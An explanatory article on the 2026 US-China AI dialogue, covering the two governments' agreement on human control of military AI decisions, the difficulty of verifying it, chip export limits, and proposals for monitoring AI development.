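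Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave for the US-China AI dialogue in November, including preventing misunderstandings, keeping human judgement in control and creating a direct channel to warn of serious incidents. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

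Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's news agency as saying that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

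The understanding would be very hard to verify. An inspector would have to know how commanders reached a decision, which would require access to some of the most secret places in either country. The understanding might still be useful as a stated norm, but it is not a precedent for inspecting data centres.

According to Frudd, Trump told reporters that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. Verification could help the United States check whether China had paused.

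Washington is also still trying to limit China's computing power. The Straits Times reports that the most advanced Nvidia chip it lets China buy is the H200, which requires a licence, and that it is moving to restrict Chinese use of chips in data centres abroad. Beijing would have reason to suspect that a shared chip registry would help the United States enforce these limits.

Analysts disagree about what the US-China dialogue on AI should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain AI development in China and modestly constrain American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the talks like an arms control negotiation. It cites the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the talks could instead produce a way to manage crises. Carnegie Endowment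 (2026) argues that talks can make AI safer in both countries and let each learn what precautions the other takes.

The published aims fit these more modest views. A warning channel carries only what each government chooses to say. It therefore avoids most of the conflict between reassuring the other side and protecting secrets, but it cannot show that either side is complying with a limit.

Some monitoring could begin without a treaty. Krawec examined how the IAEA's tools might apply to AI and rated a public database of news, research papers and chip shipments as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without any government's consent. Voluntary reports from companies were the next most feasible. Krawec gave a low rating to detailed inventories of the hardware in each data centre, which most of the proposed regimes would need, because they require a central body with the power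 to demand them.
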